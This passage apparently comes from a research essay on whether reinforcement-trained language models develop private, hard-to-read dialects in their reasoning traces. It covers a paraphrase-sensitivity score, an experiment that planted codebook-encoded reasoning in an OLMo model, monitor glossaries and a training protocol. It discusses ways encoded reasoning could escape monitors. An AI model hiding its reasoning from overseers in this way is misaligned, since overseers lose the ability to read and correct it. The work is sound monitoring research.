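paraphrasability = (ln q − ln p) ÷ −(ln q + ln p)

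A score near 0 means the rewording made little difference, and a score near −1 means it made the answer very unlikely. To validate the measure, the researchers in effect planted a private dialect by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on traces in which codes from a fixed codebook replaced numbers and key words. The score detected the coded reasoning on all three tasks, but on one of them the signal was clearest early in training and faded later, so a developer who tested only the finished model might have missed it.

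The formula can also exaggerate small changes when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 95% scores −0.67, while a fall from 50% to 40% scores only −0.14. Models usually become more confident during training, so the score could worsen even if they depended no more on their wording than before. It is safer to also report the plain loss of accuracy and compare it with the loss when the same paraphraser rewords the starting checkpoint's traces. A paraphraser that drops a needed figure or alters a line of code will cause a false alarm at any checkpoint.

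The results on ordinary models have been reassuring so far. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found no sign that encoded content contributed much to accuracy in an earlier model. In a paraphrase test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained copies of the base model on 9,000 mathematics traces from late in the model's training, either in their original wording or paraphrased, and also found little difference.

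That design could easily miss private labels. The base model hadn't been through the training that gave such labels their meaning, so it might do about as well without them. Paraphrasing a trace for the model that wrote it is a more direct test, but the paraphraser hasn't had that training either. If it rewords "aggregator" as "news site", the new trace may mislead the model and lower its accuracy. It may also copy the word unchanged and miss the private meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) makes the general point that a paraphrase can't preserve a text's meaning while removing a signal that consists of that meaning.

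### Giving the monitor a glossary

Researchers could instead explain the odd words to the monitor. If a private convention is the problem, a glossary should restore much of the lost accuracy:

share restored = (accuracy with glossary − accuracy without) ÷ (same-run reader's accuracy − accuracy without)

In the invented example, the outside reader scored 60% at the last checkpoint and the same-run reader scored 81%. If a glossary raises the outside reader's score to 76%, it closes 16 points of the 21-point gap, or about three-quarters. A glossary would do little if the text were meaningless. Sample traces from the same run could replace the glossary, and the number of traces a monitor needs before its score improves would show how hard the dialect is to learn.

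A glossary can help a monitor even if its definitions aren't needed, because an entry that defines "aggregator" as the grader also reminds the monitor to look for reasoning about grading. The baseline should therefore be a glossary of the same length that mentions graders and tests but doesn't define the odd words.

Earlier checkpoints are a good source of definitions if the model once spelled out what it now abbreviates. Researchers could also ask the model what its terms mean. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done helped monitors, but helped less when they saw only its reply and not the reasoning behind it. A model's own definitions may therefore be incomplete, and researchers should check them against how it uses the words.

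### Why one marker is not enough

A dialect can form without changing every marker. Familiar words can take on new meanings while traces stay about the same length, as may have happened with o3. A length penalty can cut function words while every reader still understands the text. Outside readers can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found that their own tests responded at different speeds, and they recommend running several at many checkpoints.

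All eight markers are also limited to what a model writes down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the computation that a model can do without writing it down. The measure is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text, and developers can calculate it before training begins. By design, it does not account for the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the trace illegible. A developer would need both kinds of measurement, since a model with low opaque serial depth could still write in an unreadable dialect, and clear traces could omit most of a model's reasoning.

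### A minimal protocol

Small open models would be enough for a first test, with steps like these:

1. **Fix the problems.** Choose about 400 that the model won't train on, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. Many should share recurring features, such as one set of tests or one answer format, and each should have a plain solution written by a person.
2. **Train matched runs.** From one starting model, train five runs with a length penalty and five without, changing only the random seed within each group. Reward only correct answers, apart from the penalty. A further group with a reward for satisfying an outside reader would test whether that pressure restores explanations.
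3. **Save checkpoints.** Keep the starting model and copies at regular intervals, and continue for a while after accuracy levels off, to see whether references keep shortening.
4. **Hold the readers constant.** Use the last checkpoint of each run as its same-run reader, and at least three unrelated outside models of similar ability. Sullivan and Koller averaged over three because each reader has probably drifted too, but three different models are unlikely to have drifted to the same place. Run every model on the same tested server, since a faulty one can produce gibberish that looks like drift.
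5. **Measure without knowing the condition.** Calculate all eight markers, and hide from annotators which checkpoint and group a trace came from. Choose the recurring things to track before reading any late traces, so that nobody picks them because they look strange.

With four checkpoints per run, this produces 16,000 traces. The annotators could work on a random sample, and software could do the rest.

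The convention account would gain strong support if references to common things shortened more than references to rare ones only in runs with the length penalty, and if the reader gap widened in those same runs. A glossary should then close much of the gap, and models from sibling runs should read the traces little better than outsiders do. If traces shortened but outside readers could still follow them, the penalty would have made the reasoning shorter but not private. If the gap widened just as much without the penalty, the penalty could not be the main cause, and random drift would become the more likely explanation.
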